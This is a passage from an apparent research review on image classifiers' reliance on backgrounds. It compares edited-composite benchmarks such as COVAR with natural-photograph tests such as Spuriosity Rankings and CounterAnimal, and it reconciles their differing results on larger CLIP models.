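Natural photographs have no seams or generated scenery, and they show situations that really occur, but pose, distance and light vary with the background. Edits can hold these fixed and combine any object with any background. COVAR puts every class on every background, which no collection of photographs is likely to do. However, edited pictures may be unrealistic. People rated COVAR's edits 4.86 out of 5 on average for preserving the object, although they might not notice the loss of small details that a classifier needs. *HullProbe* correlated strongly with worst-group accuracy, but its test ships also had grafted hulls, so the correlation doesn't help to show how much such flaws matter.

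Tests on edited and unedited photographs agree on several points. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorts natural photographs by how strongly they show misleading cues and compares 89 models. Adversarially trained ResNets did worst relative to their overall accuracy, as expected from the tests with composites. Adding a final layer trained on ImageNet to a fixed CLIP encoder also made it less robust, which supports the earlier suggestion that such a layer can bring back reliance on backgrounds. Both kinds of test also show large differences between categories, and in *Spuriosity Rankings* these differences are similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.69.

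Results on COVAR and CounterAnimal seem to conflict about larger CLIP models. On COVAR, the background caused at least as large a share of errors in larger models as in smaller ones, while on CounterAnimal the gap in error rate between hard photographs, which have unusual backgrounds, and easy ones shrank as the models grew. Much of the conflict arises because COVAR's measure is a share of errors and CounterAnimal's is a difference between error rates. Among the CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, the gap fell from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the larger ViT-bigG/14. But the smaller model's error rate was 1.7 times as high on the hard photographs as on the easy ones (46.8% and 26.8%), and the larger model's was 1.9 times as high (23.0% and 12.4%). The larger model made fewer errors on both sets, but the proportional reduction was no greater on the hard photographs.

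A more direct comparison would test the same categories with both edited and unedited photographs. At least five animals, including the vulture and the black swan, appear in both CounterAnimal and Agarwal and colleagues' edited pictures. If a classifier loses much more accuracy on unedited photographs of vultures in trees than on pictures edited to put vultures in trees, the cause is probably the pose or the branches. If it loses more on the edited pictures, the cause is more likely the editing.
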